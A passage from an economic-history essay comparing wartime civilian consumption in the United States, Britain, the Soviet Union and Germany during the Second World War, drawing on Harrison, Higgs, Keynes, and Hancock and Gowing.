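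Civilians bought about 5 percent more shoes a year from 1942 to 1944 than in 1941, even though shoes were rationed. They ate more ice cream but less butter, perhaps partly because butter consumption was already in long-term decline. Supplies of sugar and coffee fell somewhat because the ships that carried them were needed for the war.

New cars and household appliances largely disappeared. *Consumer spending in World War II* (Henderson, 2015) compares government surveys of city families for 1941 and 1944. Between those years, average spending on buying and running cars fell from $198 to $93, and on furnishings and equipment from $104 to $79. Spending on clothing rose from $247 to $385 and on food from $637 to $863, but these amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for much of the increase.

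Price indexes handle unavailable goods badly, because there is no price to record. A family that wanted a refrigerator but spent the money on clothes instead is counted as consuming as much as before. Civilians lost less than the halt in production suggests, since most people kept using the cars and appliances they already had. However, rationing of gasoline and tires limited how far they could drive.

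Builders also put up very little new civilian housing. Mason notes that the average number of people per dwelling still fell slightly, because so many men had moved into military quarters. But there were severe local shortages in the centers of war production, where millions of workers moved. Higgs reports that many of them paid the costs of moving and then had to live in crowded, poorly maintained housing.

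### Longer hours and more equal incomes

Americans worked much more for what they consumed. Higgs reports that the share of people aged 14 and over in civilian jobs rose from 47.6 percent in 1940 to 57.9 percent in 1944, as teenagers left school, women took paid work and older people came out of retirement. The average week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 to 45.2 hours. More people worked at night, and factory work became more dangerous. For each hour worked, disabling injuries were over 30 percent more common in 1943 than in 1940.

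Measures of consumption don't account for the extra work people did. The employed share of the population rose by 22 percent, while official consumption per head rose by 5 percent, so consumption per job fell by about 14 percent. Consumption per hour worked fell further, because the working week grew longer. But as Rockoff and Higgs both acknowledge, a job was itself an improvement for people who had been looking for work for years.

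The gains were also unevenly spread. The share of income going to the top tenth of earners fell from 45 percent in 1940 to 33 percent in 1945, according to figures Mason cites. If average consumption was roughly flat, many people with low incomes must have consumed more. Higgs thinks the average fell, but he accepts that rationing, price controls and more equal pay could still have let these people consume more.

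### The choice of starting year

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. Mason's production figures start in 1939, when unemployment was still high, while Higgs starts from 1941, when civilian output was at its prewar peak. The table shows the percentage change from each possible starting year to 1944.

| Measure | Since 1939 | Since 1940 | Since 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output minus military output | −4 | −11 | −15 |
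| Output without war goods (Higgs) | +5 | −3 | −12 |
| Private consumption and fixed investment | +11 | +4 | −4 |
| Consumption per head, official prices | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| Consumption per head, Friedman and Schwartz prices | +2 | −2 | −6 |

The third row comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real final expenditures by U.S. residents*. The first three measures differ because they use different prices and treat government services and inventories differently. Even on Higgs's series, output without war goods was higher in 1944 than in 1939, but it was not higher than in 1941 on any of the five measures.

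Mason's claim that civilian production barely fell therefore depends on starting in 1939. The claim that living standards rose depends on both the starting year and the price index. But growth in total output covered most of the increase in war output from any of the three years, about 95 percent since 1939, 85 percent since 1940 and 73 percent since 1941. These fractions rely on official munitions prices, but even the lowest would stay above half unless the official increase in war output was nearly twice the true one. From each starting year, food supplies rose and civilian investment fell steeply. Consumption per head stayed within about 10 percent of its earlier level on both price indexes.

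Consumption in 1944 can also be compared with what it would have been without the war. It might have kept rising, since it had grown by more than 5 percent in both 1939 and 1940 and by 7 percent in 1941, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis series. Mason doubts that the recovery would have continued by itself, because income per head had grown by less than 2 percent in total from 1929 to 1939.

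Economists address this question by estimating a multiplier, the amount by which total output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. At a multiplier of 1, all the war output is additional, while below 1 some of it replaces civilian output. Studies that Fishback cites in VoxEU put the multiplier at 1.8 while the economy still had unused capacity and at 0.88 once manufacturing had reached its limits in late 1941. This fits Rockoff's view in *From Plowshares to Swords* (1995) that idle resources mattered before the United States entered the war but much less afterwards.

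Robert Barro estimated a multiplier of 0.6 for the war as a whole, so each dollar of war spending displaced about 40 cents of private activity. Applied to the first table, his estimate implies that without the war, civilian output in 1944 would have been about 27 percent above its 1939 level instead of 4 percent below it. Gillian Brunet's more recent estimate of 0.3 for the national economy implies a larger loss.

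## Britain: rationing and deferred pay

British civilians consumed 16 percent less in real terms in 1943 than in 1938, and most of the fall had happened by 1941. These figures come from the *Statistical Summary of the Period* in the official history, *British War Economy* (Hancock and Gowing, 1949).

### How war spending passed half of national income

Britain mobilized late. According to Harrison, the government insisted until March 1938 that rearmament should not disturb normal trade, and until March 1939 it saw no need to re-equip the army on a large scale. Weekly war spending then increased from £33 million in April 1940 to £52 million in June, as France collapsed. On the official figures, war spending rose from 7 percent of national income in 1938 to 52 percent in 1941 (53 percent in Harrison's table).

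Consumption supplied 21 of those 45 points, as its share of national income fell from 79 to 58 percent. Domestic investment supplied another 11, falling from 6 percent of national income to minus 5 percent as the country ran down its buildings, machines and stocks. A further 11 came from abroad, as Britain sold foreign assets and borrowed, and civil government supplied the last 2. Because total output was growing, the volume of consumption fell less than its share did, by 14 percent.

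Britain could make this shift despite depending on imports because it did not have to pay for all of them with exports. Export volume fell by 44 percent between 1938 and 1941, which freed workers and factories for the war. Overseas credit and, from 1941, American aid helped pay for imports. Shipping limited imports more than money did. Imports not carried by tanker fell from about 55 million tons a year before the war to 30.5 million in 1941 and 22.9 million in 1942.

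### Which goods civilians gave up

The table shows consumption at 1938 prices, with 1938 as 100.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 80 | 84 | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| Clothing | 62 | 61 | 55 | 62 | 63 |
| Household goods | 57 | 43 | 37 | 35 | 42 |
| Private motoring | 24 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Travel | 91 | 107 | 114 | 115 | 132 |
| Tobacco | 111 | 116 | 115 | 116 | 127 |
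| Entertainments | 117 | 136 | 139 | 141 | 147 |
| All consumption | 86 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 91 |

Food consumption was lowest in 1941, clothing in 1943 and household goods in 1944. Private motoring had almost disappeared by 1943. Clothing, household goods and motoring made up only a fifth of consumption in 1938, but by 1943 their decline equaled about 70 percent of the total fall. As in the United States, people could make do for a while with what they already owned. Spending on tobacco and entertainment rose, though Allied troops stationed in Britain did some of the buying.

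The population grew slightly, so total consumption per head fell by about 18 percent between 1938 and 1943. Hancock and Gowing's chapter *The Civilian Economy* also reprints an official comparison of consumption per civilian in Britain and North America. By this measure, British consumption in 1944 was 16 percent below its 1938 level, while American and Canadian consumption were each 16 percent above their 1939 levels. Food consumption per civilian was down 11 percent in Britain and up 8 percent in the United States.

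The historians call such figures only "the very crudest guide" to living standards. Like the American figures, they do not account for declining quality and restricted choice, so they understate the fall.

### Keynes's plan

Keynes published *How to Pay for the War* in February 1940, when Britain still had more than a million unemployed and many people thought it could fight the war and consume more at the same time. He argued that full employment would raise incomes without giving people anything more to buy.

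Suppose an economy makes 100 units of consumer goods and pays people £100 for making them. In wartime, new workers and longer hours raise output to 120 units and incomes to £120, but the government takes 30 units. People now have £120 to spend on 90 units, which cost £90 at the old prices. The remaining £30 has to go somewhere:

- **Inflation.** Prices rise by a third, so £120 buys only 90 units. The extra £30 goes to sellers as profit, and the government taxes some of it and borrows much of the rest. The lenders are then owed money after the war, while the workers have nothing to show for their extra hours.
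- **Taxes.** The government takes the £30 directly. Workers still consume 90 units and have no claim to anything later.
- **Compulsory saving.** The government holds back £30 of pay until after the war. Workers consume the same 90 units but own the £30.

Voluntary saving would also work if there were enough of it, but Keynes thought that was very unlikely.

He calculated the British gap in three steps, at prewar prices:

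1. Higher output could supply another £825 million a year. Postponed upkeep and investment could supply £450 million, and foreign assets and loans £350 million. That made £1,625 million.
2. The government would need £1,850 million more than before the war, so consumption had to fall by £225 million. (A later chapter of the book puts the cut at £175 million or more.)
3. Producing the extra output would add £825 million to incomes. People would therefore have £825 million more to spend and £225 million less to buy, which left £1,050 million to keep out of the shops.

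Keynes estimated that the government still had to raise £950 million beyond the voluntary saving he expected. Many in the labor movement wanted the rich to pay it. But taking everything that anyone had left above £500 a year would raise only £625 million. Taking everything above £250 would raise just about enough, but it would leave people in that group with less than a quarter of their incomes. People earning less than £250, who made up 88 percent of the population, therefore had to contribute.

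Keynes proposed to raise about half the money through taxes, mostly on higher incomes, and the rest through deferred pay, which would go into each worker's blocked savings account at 2.5 percent interest. The government would release the savings when the first postwar slump began, because extra spending would then create jobs instead of raising prices. A tax on wealth would cover the repayment.

Keynes also wanted to protect poorer families with a cheap ration of necessities and an allowance of 5 shillings a week for each child (there were 20 shillings in a pound). A married man earning 75 shillings a week would have 10 shillings and sixpence deferred, but if he had two young children, the allowances would make up all but sixpence of it. Keynes estimated that total consumption would fall by about a third for people with incomes above £250 and not at all for those below.

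His figures were too optimistic. A cut of £225 million was about 6 percent of prewar consumption, and the actual fall by 1941 was more than twice that.

### The 1941 budget and the post-war credits

Keynes was working at the Treasury by the time of the April 1941 budget. According to Hancock and Gowing in *The Cost of Increasing Effort*, he and the government's economists separately estimated the coming year's gap between incomes and the supply of consumer goods at about £500 million. Keynes expected incomes to rise by at least £150 million and supply to fall by at least £350 million, while the economists expected a rise of £100 million and a fall of £400 million.

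The budget covered half of this gap with taxes. It raised the standard rate of income tax from 42.5 to 50 percent and reduced tax-free allowances, which brought in 3.25 million new taxpayers. The government treated the extra tax from the lower allowances as "post-war credits", which it promised to repay after the war. These credits were Keynes's deferred pay, collected through income tax. To cover the rest, the government relied heavily on a campaign for voluntary saving.

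The credits were much smaller than Keynes had wanted. They came to £765 million over the five tax years from 1941–42 to 1945–46, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Hansard 1978). They averaged about £150 million a year, whereas Keynes's plan would have deferred £600 million a year, measured at prewar prices, which were lower. The total was equal to about 6 percent of what the central government borrowed from 1941 to 1945.

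Repayment took decades. At the end of 1971 the government still owed holders £137 million, according to Hansard's *Post-war Credits*, and an MP asked how far the interest had made up for the pound's loss of value. The government had just announced a final repayment scheme that would add 38 percent to every credit as interest (Hansard, 1971). From 1973 anyone entitled to a credit could claim it without restriction, and by 1978 the government had repaid more than 93 percent of the original sum.

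### Rations, points and coupons

Keynes had objected to relying on rationing and price controls. He argued that identical rations waste goods because people's needs differ, and that any money left over would drive up the prices of unrationed goods. But taxes and saving did not remove enough spending power, and price controls alone caused shortages. About 20 groceries became hard to find after the Ministry of Food froze their prices in January 1941. The government therefore extended rationing, using a different method for each kind of good.

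**Fixed rations** gave everyone the same amount of a staple such as tea, margarine or cheese. The meat ration was an amount of money instead of a weight, so people could choose between a little of an expensive cut and more of a cheap one. It fell from 2 shillings and 2 pence in the autumn of 1940 to 1 shilling in March 1941, mainly because refrigerated ships were scarce.

**Points** covered foods that were too varied or too scarce for a fixed ration. From December 1941 each person had an allowance of points to spend on canned meat, fish and beans at any shop. Every item had a price in points as well as in money, and the Ministry of Food could raise the points price of whatever was running short. This partly met Keynes's objection, because people could choose what to buy. The ministry's own experts had opposed the scheme as unworkable, but the public liked it immediately.

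Clothing coupons worked in the same way and began six months earlier, in June 1941, when civilian supplies of wool and cotton were down to a fifth of normal. Without coupons, richer people would have bought up the stocks. The first ration let people with low incomes buy at least as much as usual. The cabinet considered producing enough clothes to make rationing unnecessary, but that would have taken 350,000 workers and 200,000 tons of materials from the war effort. In 1942 it cut the ration by about a quarter, which reduced adults' purchases to around half their prewar volume.

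**Utility goods** were meant to control clothing prices, which coupons could not do. Manufacturers, like those in the United States, preferred to make expensive clothes, and the government couldn't set a maximum price for a vaguely described garment. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for civilian industry, therefore specified the weight, width and weave of Utility cloth and set maximum prices for the cloth and the clothes made from it. Makers were largely free to choose the style of a dress or coat. Utility clothes reached the shops in quantity in 1942, and clothing prices finally began to fall.

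The ministry later extended the idea to furniture, which could be bought only by people with a permit, such as newlyweds and families who had lost their homes in the bombing. Officials also considered a points scheme for pans, crockery and bedding, but gave it up because supplies were so small that the ration would have been worth less than twopence per person per week.

Much of the money that people couldn't spend on rationed goods went on beer, tobacco and entertainment, or into savings. *Household behaviour under rationing* describes a major increase in household saving in the countries that rationed consumer goods. Economists call this repressed inflation, because price controls and rationing hold back excess spending power without removing it.

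### Closing factories and plowing up pasture

The Board of Trade also limited what manufacturers could sell at home. From September 1940 it held sales of cotton and linen to 37.5 percent of their level a year earlier, and in the spring of 1941 it lowered the limit to 20 percent. These cuts left many factories half empty. In 1941 the board began to concentrate each industry's remaining work in a few "nucleus" firms that could run close to capacity, so that other firms could close and release their workers and buildings.

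Hancock and Gowing think the principle was sound but criticize how the board applied it. Cotton spinning shrank too far, and officials spent months reorganizing carpet and piano makers before the government banned almost all of their production within a year. The limits on sales were also too uniform. By 1942 the trouble caused by shortages of saucepans and cups far outweighed the labor and materials saved, and these industries proved very hard to expand again. From then on, the board banned luxuries outright and tried to protect the supply of essentials. It never managed to reorganize the shops, because small retailers and their supporters in Parliament resisted.

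Farmers had to replace food that ships could no longer bring. A ton of grain feeds more people as bread than as pork, so the government had farmers plow up pasture for crops and keep fewer pigs and poultry. The campaign began in 1940 and aimed to add 2.5 million acres of cropland. The government also changed farm prices to favor milk and potatoes over beef. Imports of animal feed almost stopped at the end of 1940. Imports under the Ministry of Food's program fell by 28 percent between 1941 and 1942, yet real food consumption rose by 5 percent.

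In 1940 a committee of scientists calculated that wholemeal bread, oatmeal, fats, milk, potatoes and vegetables could meet all the country's nutritional needs, and it recommended a rapid cut in livestock. The government refused to slaughter herds on that scale, partly because the statistics behind the proposal were poor. It was trying to keep people healthy and willing to work, which required far more than bare subsistence. In 1941 it kept white bread on sale and unrationed, although browner flour would have saved shipping space, because it thought switching to it would hurt morale at a bad moment. In 1942 it set aside shipping for 112,000 tons of tobacco for the same reason.

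### Nutrition, fairness and discontent

Official estimates put civilian food supplies in 1940 at about 2,800 calories per person a day, down from 3,000 before the war, with protein only slightly below its pre-war level. Meat supplies per person were down by nearly a quarter in 1941. The Ministry of Food believed it could see signs of malnutrition that spring, but Hancock and Gowing found too little evidence to prove or disprove this.

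Averages also hide large differences in prewar diets. *How hungry were the poor in late 1930s Britain?* (Gazeley, Newell and colleagues, 2022) found that working-class households with an unemployed head had diets with about 20 percent less energy than those whose head had work. Registered unemployment fell from 1.27 million in June 1939 to 60,000 in June 1943. Work, subsidized food and guaranteed rations probably improved the diets of many of the poorest families even as average consumption fell.

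People with more money could still eat better. The government never rationed restaurant meals, though in 1942, after complaints about luxury dining, it limited their price to 5 shillings. Soldiers' families were worse off than most. In early 1942 a private's wife with two children received 38 shillings a week, and she often could not afford the more expensive points foods. Repeated criticism in Parliament helped raise the allowance to 60 shillings by 1944.

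Coal miners complained most bitterly, because the government barred them from leaving a dangerous job while their neighbors earned more in munitions factories. In early 1942 they ranked about 59th in earnings among roughly 100 industries. After unrest in the coalfields, an official inquiry awarded them a raise that moved them to 23rd, but pay disputes broke out again in the autumn of 1943.

Official consumption figures don't show how much people bought illegally. People had plenty of opportunity, since shopkeepers kept scarce food under the counter and private stocks of raw materials escaped control. But the rationing system kept working until the end of the war, which suggests that most people accepted it. Hancock and Gowing judge that the cut in living standards was about right and that morale stayed high. As official historians they may have been inclined to approve, but they think some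 of the cuts in investment went too deep. The effects on housing were among the worst. By the end of 1942, 2.5 million families were living in bombed houses that had received only emergency repairs.

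## The Soviet Union: mobilization near subsistence

The Soviet Union was much poorer than Britain before the war, and at the worst point of the war its living standards were roughly 40 percent below their prewar level. British civilians gave up about a sixth of their prewar consumption.

The Soviet military share rose 44 points between 1940 and 1942, to 61 percent, partly because output shrank. The table gives the underlying quantities from *The Soviet Union*, Harrison's 1998 chapter, in billions of rubles at 1937 prices. The last row is output plus net imports minus military spending.

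| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National product (GNP) | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
| Net imports | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Military spending | 43.9 | 61.8 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
| Left for civilian use | 210.0 | 157.2 | 73.2 | 91.2 | 126.0 |

Civilian use fell by 136.8 billion rubles, or 65 percent, in two years. Most of this loss came from a fall in output of 87.1 billion, while military spending rose by 57.5 billion. If output had stayed at its 1940 level, military spending in 1942 would have taken 40 percent of it instead of 61 percent.

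### Estimating the collapse

Harrison first estimated, using American research from the 1960s, that output fell by 43 percent between 1940 and 1942. *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* (1989) explains why this was too pessimistic. The American figures relied on an official Soviet index of arms production that understated wartime growth. Factories were introducing better weapons at lower prices than the old ones, and the index recorded part of the improvement as a fall in value. With a corrected index, industrial output in 1944 was 20 percent above its 1940 level instead of 18 percent below, and national income fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. The 1998 chapter, which uses archival records and more than 250 series for individual products, puts the fall in national income at 34 percent.

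The military share is even more sensitive to prices. By 1943 long production runs had cut weapon prices by about 40 percent, while scarcity had raised food prices about tenfold from the prewar level in the markets where collective farmers sold their surplus. The price of food relative to weapons had therefore risen about 17-fold. Gosplan, the state planning agency, calculated the military share for 1942 as 38 percent at current prices and 57 percent at prewar prices.

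Harrison's 1989 calculations put military spending at 101 percent of national income in 1943 at 1937 prices, but below 30 percent in 1944 at current prices. He rejected both figures, and the 61 percent in his later work rests on better evidence about the defense budget. But he thinks the current-price share is still informative, because high food prices meant that keeping civilians alive had become very expensive, which limited how much more the state could take.

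### Moving factories and losing farmland

The Soviet Union had 197 million people in mid-1941. Germany invaded that June, and by late 1942 the country had lost territory where about 85 million people had lived in 1939.

Many of the arms factories were in the threatened south and west. As Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa*, officials had discussed spreading production into the interior, but expanding existing sites was always cheaper. Nobody had planned an evacuation, because it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get that far. After the invasion, planners kept issuing production plans for factories that existed only on paper. A few senior officials with almost unlimited personal authority improvised the removal of the big munitions plants to the Urals and Siberia. Meanwhile, factories and city administrations in the interior converted to war production without waiting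 for orders from Moscow, often using prewar contingency plans.

Industry lost a great deal of production time to the evacuation, but arms output in 1942 was still more than three times its 1940 level. The number of workers in specialized arms plants rose only from 1.8 to 2.7 million, so most of the increase came from higher output per worker. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2008) traces this higher productivity to the 1930s, when the government forced arms makers to replace craft methods with mass production and interchangeable parts. The weapons built in that period were much less useful than the new methods. Industry had built nearly 30,000 tanks and over 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but the army immediately lost many of those still in stock or found them unusable.

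Farming had no such gain in efficiency. It had employed more than half of all Soviet workers in 1940, but its workforce fell from 49 million to 24 million by 1942 as the country lost territory and the army called up men. The army also took horses and machinery. By 1945, women made up 80 percent of collective farm workers, and they did most of the work by hand. Farm output in 1942 was 61 percent lower than in 1940. Output per person on the Soviet side would have fallen by about 30 percent even if no one had left the occupied regions, and the arrival of refugees made the actual fall larger.

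### The crisis of 1942 and the partial recovery

The government had put so much into the army and the arms plants that it was undermining war production. Steel and fuel output fell as much as consumer goods output, and arms factories could not run without metal, power and railways. In 1942 gross investment was zero, so the country was not replacing buildings and machines that wore out, and total consumption was half its 1940 level. Harrison judges that the country could have kept this up for only a few more months at most.

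By the winter of 1941, Soviet leaders understood that they also had to revive the civilian economy. They tried emergency programs for heavy industry and the harvest, but lacked the resources to make them work until the victory at Stalingrad, the first recovery of output and larger deliveries of Allied aid eased the pressure. In 1943 the economy had about 30 billion rubles more to use than in 1942, of which 18 billion went to civilian purposes. In 1944 it had a further 39 billion, of which 35 billion went to civilian purposes. Civilian industry's output in 1944 was still only half its 1940 level.

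*Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison, 1993) describes reports by B. Sukharevskii, who was in charge of the national accounts at Gosplan, the state planning agency. At the end of 1943 he reported that about two-thirds of the resources taken from civilian uses between 1940 and 1942 had come from consumption, although investment had been cut by a larger proportion. In 1943 investment gained much more than consumption, because arms plants could now process more metal than the steel industry supplied. Harrison warns that the underlying statistics were poor.

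Sukharevskii also argued that the early sources of war output could be used only once. The state had taken workers and materials from civilian industry, emptied stockpiles, lengthened the working day and lowered living standards. By 1943, any further growth had to come from higher output per worker, savings in materials and more heavy industry.

### Rations, market food and hunger

The official rationing system covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and state employees. Ration sizes depended on job and status, and bread supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories and protein. The state did not guarantee full rations, and even when it delivered them, only a privileged minority of essential workers received enough to live on.

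Everyone else had to find more food. They grew some on their own plots or on land farmed by organizations, and bought some at collective-farm markets. In 1943 these markets accounted for 68 percent of retail spending but only 24 percent of the goods sold, measured at 1940 prices. State and cooperative shops sold about a third of their prewar volume.

Collective farmers received no such rations. They lived on what remained of the harvest after the state took its share, and on what they grew for themselves. In the First World War, Russian peasants had kept food while the cities went hungry, but in the Second, farmers suffered as well.

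Harrison estimates that household consumption per worker reached its lowest point in 1943, at about three-fifths of its 1940 level, and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. Consumption was still falling in 1943, even though civilian resources were growing, because the government was using more of them to rebuild productive capital. Rearmament had already reduced consumption somewhat by 1940.

Historians know much less about the number of deaths from hunger than about military deaths. About 26.6 million Soviet citizens died because of the war, 8.7 million of them in the armed forces. Most of the rest were civilians, but that number combines deaths from German killings, bombing, hunger and disease. The worst famine was in besieged Leningrad, where hunger and related causes killed about a million people, two-fifths of the prewar population.

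Recorded deaths behind the front rose from 18 per thousand people in 1940 to 24 in 1942, and Harrison thinks these figures are incomplete. In Siberia, far from the fighting, the rate in 1942 was 29 per thousand in towns and 21 in the countryside. The death rate fell after 1942, which he attributes to the earlier deaths of the most vulnerable people rather than to better conditions.

His estimates of the total toll of hunger are hard to reconcile. *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison, 2005) refers to millions of hunger deaths, whereas the 2008 chapter estimates at least 2,000 premature civilian deaths behind the battlefield on an average day in 1942, or at least 730,000 over the year. People in Leningrad and in labor camps made up a disproportionate share of these deaths. The chapter says that no city except Leningrad suffered outright famine, although hunger was widespread.

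### The limit set by subsistence

A poor country can devote less of its output to war because its people need most of it to survive. Let *y* be output per head, after setting aside enough to replace worn-out capital. Let *c* be the subsistence floor, the level of civilian consumption per head below which people can no longer work or survive. The most the state can take is *y* − *c* per head, so the largest share of output it can take without running down capital or receiving aid is:

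maximum share = (*y* − *c*) / *y* = 1 − *c*/*y*

Suppose output per head is 100 units and people need 40 to subsist. The state can take the other 60, or 60 percent of output. If an invasion cuts output per head by 30 percent, to 70 units, people still need 40, so the state can take only 30, which is half as much as before and 43 percent of the reduced output.

Suppose the war still requires 45 units, or 64 percent of the reduced output. Civilians are left with 25, which is 15 below the floor. The country can cover the gap for a time by letting capital worth 10 units wear out and receiving 5 units of aid. Without those 15 units, people starve or the army gets less.

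Harrison describes the Soviet position in 1942 in a similar way, though he does not use this formula. He defines a civilian minimum, which would keep the population and the capital stock from shrinking, and a military minimum, which would replace the army's losses. The military minimum was very high. In the winter of 1941, Soviet forces at the front could lose a sixth of their aircraft and a tenth of their armored vehicles in a week. Harrison considers it plausible that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to meet both minimums. The army grew that year, while the population and the capital stock shrank.

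The formula is too optimistic for the Soviet case because it treats all output as interchangeable. A government can convert a tractor plant to make tanks much more easily than it can shift production from tanks to food. Soviet national product per worker, counting soldiers as workers, was about 4 percent higher in 1942 than in 1940, because the workforce had shrunk slightly more than output. But the gains were in weapons and military service, while food output per person had fallen steeply.

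The Soviet figures still give a rough idea of the limit. The war took 56 percent of national product in 1942, excluding what net imports supplied. People were starving and capital was wearing out, so the sustainable share must have been lower.

### Why the economy did not collapse

Russia's economy had disintegrated in the First World War, and in 1942 the Soviet economy was only about 70 percent as large as Germany's. Harrison therefore thinks its survival needs explaining. His 2005 chapter treats the war effort as the result of individual choices. A citizen can serve the state, and he calls such people "mice", or steal food, desert and seize property, and he calls such people "rats". People choose whichever pays better, and this depends on what others do:

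- **Serving** brings a share in the benefits of a successful defense. These benefits shrink as more people stop serving, because output falls and defeat becomes more likely.
- **Stealing** pays well at first, when there is plenty to take and little risk of punishment. It pays less as more people do it, because there is less left to steal and the authorities respond. When defeat looks likely it pays more again, because thieves can hope that the enemy will let them keep stolen land or equipment.

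A war economy can therefore survive some theft. If a few more people start stealing, their gains drop below the benefits of serving and some of them stop. But beyond a certain number of thieves, stealing is more rewarding than serving, and each new thief gives others more reason to steal. Harrison calls this threshold the "point of collapse". In 1942 lost territory and hunger had made serving less rewarding and stealing more tempting, so a smaller shock than before could have pushed the country past the threshold.

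Expectations mattered because people who foresaw defeat had reasons to prepare for it. In October 1941, when Muscovites wrongly believed that Stalin had fled, crowds rioted and looted. Some collective farmers secretly agreed on how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. The government concealed defeats and executed people for spreading rumors about them, even rumors that may have been true. Hitler also helped Stalin by refusing to make concessions to Russian peasants, and the brutality of the occupation gave people a strong reason to resist.

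Coercion made disloyalty more dangerous. An order of August 1941 penalized the families of soldiers who let themselves be captured, and another in July 1942 placed military police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without permission. Courts sentenced hundreds of thousands of workers to prisons and labor camps for leaving war jobs. People who stole food or forged ration cards risked execution, but both crimes remained common.

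The state's control of the harvest kept soldiers and workers fed, if badly. In the First World War, peasants decided how much grain to eat and how much to sell, and the cities and the army got what was left. Under Stalin's collectivization of farming, which began in 1930, the state took its share first and peasants lived on the remainder. Harrison finds that the state's share of grain was above its 1940 level in every year of the war. Even before the war, collectivization had destroyed much of the country's livestock and contributed to a famine that killed millions.

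Harrison's model is hard to test because, as he concedes, nobody can measure how close the country came to collapse. The model also makes the chance of defeat depend only on how much each side produced. The historian Richard Overy had criticized Harrison's earlier work for leaving no room for morale, politics, technology and organization. Harrison partly accepts this criticism for the eastern front, where he argues that the two sides' resources were so evenly matched that these other factors decided the outcome.

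Allied aid could also matter more than its size suggests. It added only about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942, but this equaled 11 percent of the resources left for civilian use. Although most of the aid went directly to the army, it probably left more domestic output for households. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin told him several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without the aid.

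## Germany: when its economy turned to war

German arms output peaked in the summer of 1944, almost five years after the war began, but military spending had already passed half of national product in 1941. Historians have disagreed since 1945 about when Germany turned its economy to war.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military share of GNP (percent) | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
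| Munitions output (billions of 1944 dollars) | – | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Combat aircraft (thousands) | – | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns (thousands) | – | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Armed forces (millions) | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

The munitions row is an estimate by Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the US War Production Board, who valued every country's weapons at American prices. The other rows come from Harrison's 1998 chapter. The military share rose fastest before 1942, and weapons output rose fastest afterwards.

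### The short-war interpretation

The older view dates the turn to 1942. Nicholas Kaldor (1946), Burton Klein (1959) and Alan Milward (1965) developed it, drawing on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. They argued that Hitler had planned short campaigns that Germany could fight with a limited stock of weapons and little sacrifice by consumers. This strategy failed in December 1941, when the Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Albert Speer became armaments minister two months later and, on this view, finally mobilized the economy.

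Much of the evidence fits the view that Germany mobilized its economy late. On Goldsmith's estimate, German munitions output did not grow between 1940 and 1941, while British output rose from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion. This put Britain ahead of Germany in 1941, despite its smaller economy. The share of German workers in metalworking, engineering, chemicals and related industries was 14.1 percent in 1939 and 14.2 percent in 1943, while the British share rose from 15.8 to 23 percent. Harrison noted in 1988 that German working hours were no higher in 1942 than in 1939. Authority over production was divided among rivals. Hermann Göring ran the aircraft industry, for example, while the army and the economics ministry had their own responsibilities.

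The increase after 1941 was dramatic. An index prepared for Speer's ministry shows arms output more than tripling between early 1942 and July 1944. The statistician Rolf Wagenführ estimated that the number of arms workers grew by only 30 percent over the same period, so output per worker seemed to have more than doubled. Historians credited Speer's reforms, which Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, summarize:

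- He cut the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, so that factories could make longer runs.
- Firms stopped polishing and lacquering parts where this added nothing to a weapon's effectiveness.
- Committees of manufacturers shared technical knowledge with less efficient firms.
- From May 1942, fixed-price contracts generally replaced contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a percentage. Under the old contracts, a firm that cut its costs also cut its profit.

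Kaldor called Speer's administration "the single great success which the German war economy can record".

### The case for an earlier turn

Richard Overy, Werner Abelshauser and Adam Tooze have argued that Germany turned its economy to war much earlier. Their strongest evidence is that Germany's military share in 1941 was about the same as Britain's, at 56 percent against 55 on the same net measure. Harrison calculated the German figure from Klein's own national accounts, so much of the evidence against the older view was already in the data used to support it.

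Rearmament had used up most of Germany's slack before the war. Between 1932 and 1938, GNP grew by almost three times as much as military spending because unemployed people were returning to work. But unemployment fell below 4 percent in 1938, so any further large increase in military spending had to come mainly from diverting output from other uses or from resources abroad.

Investment figures also support the revision. Historians long lacked reliable data on industrial investment under the Nazis. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, built new series from neglected records and found a very large boom from 1936–37, aimed mainly at expanding the industrial base for war. Arms purchases stagnated between 1937 and 1939, but investment in munitions plants kept growing. A government that expected only short wars would have had less reason to build so much capacity.

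Short campaigns were compatible with preparation for a long war. In his lecture slides, Harrison says that German leaders planned for each campaign to be short but expected the struggle for world domination to last for years. He had accepted much of the older view in 1988, but by 1998 he thought it inaccurate and cited his own earlier article as an example of it.

### What was left for civilians

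The older view is most clearly wrong in claiming that Germany spared its consumers. The table gives estimates of the volume of goods and services left for civilian use, including net imports, with 1939 as 100.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 100 | 84 | 75 | 66 | 61 |
| Britain | 100 | 87 | 79 | 77 | 73 |

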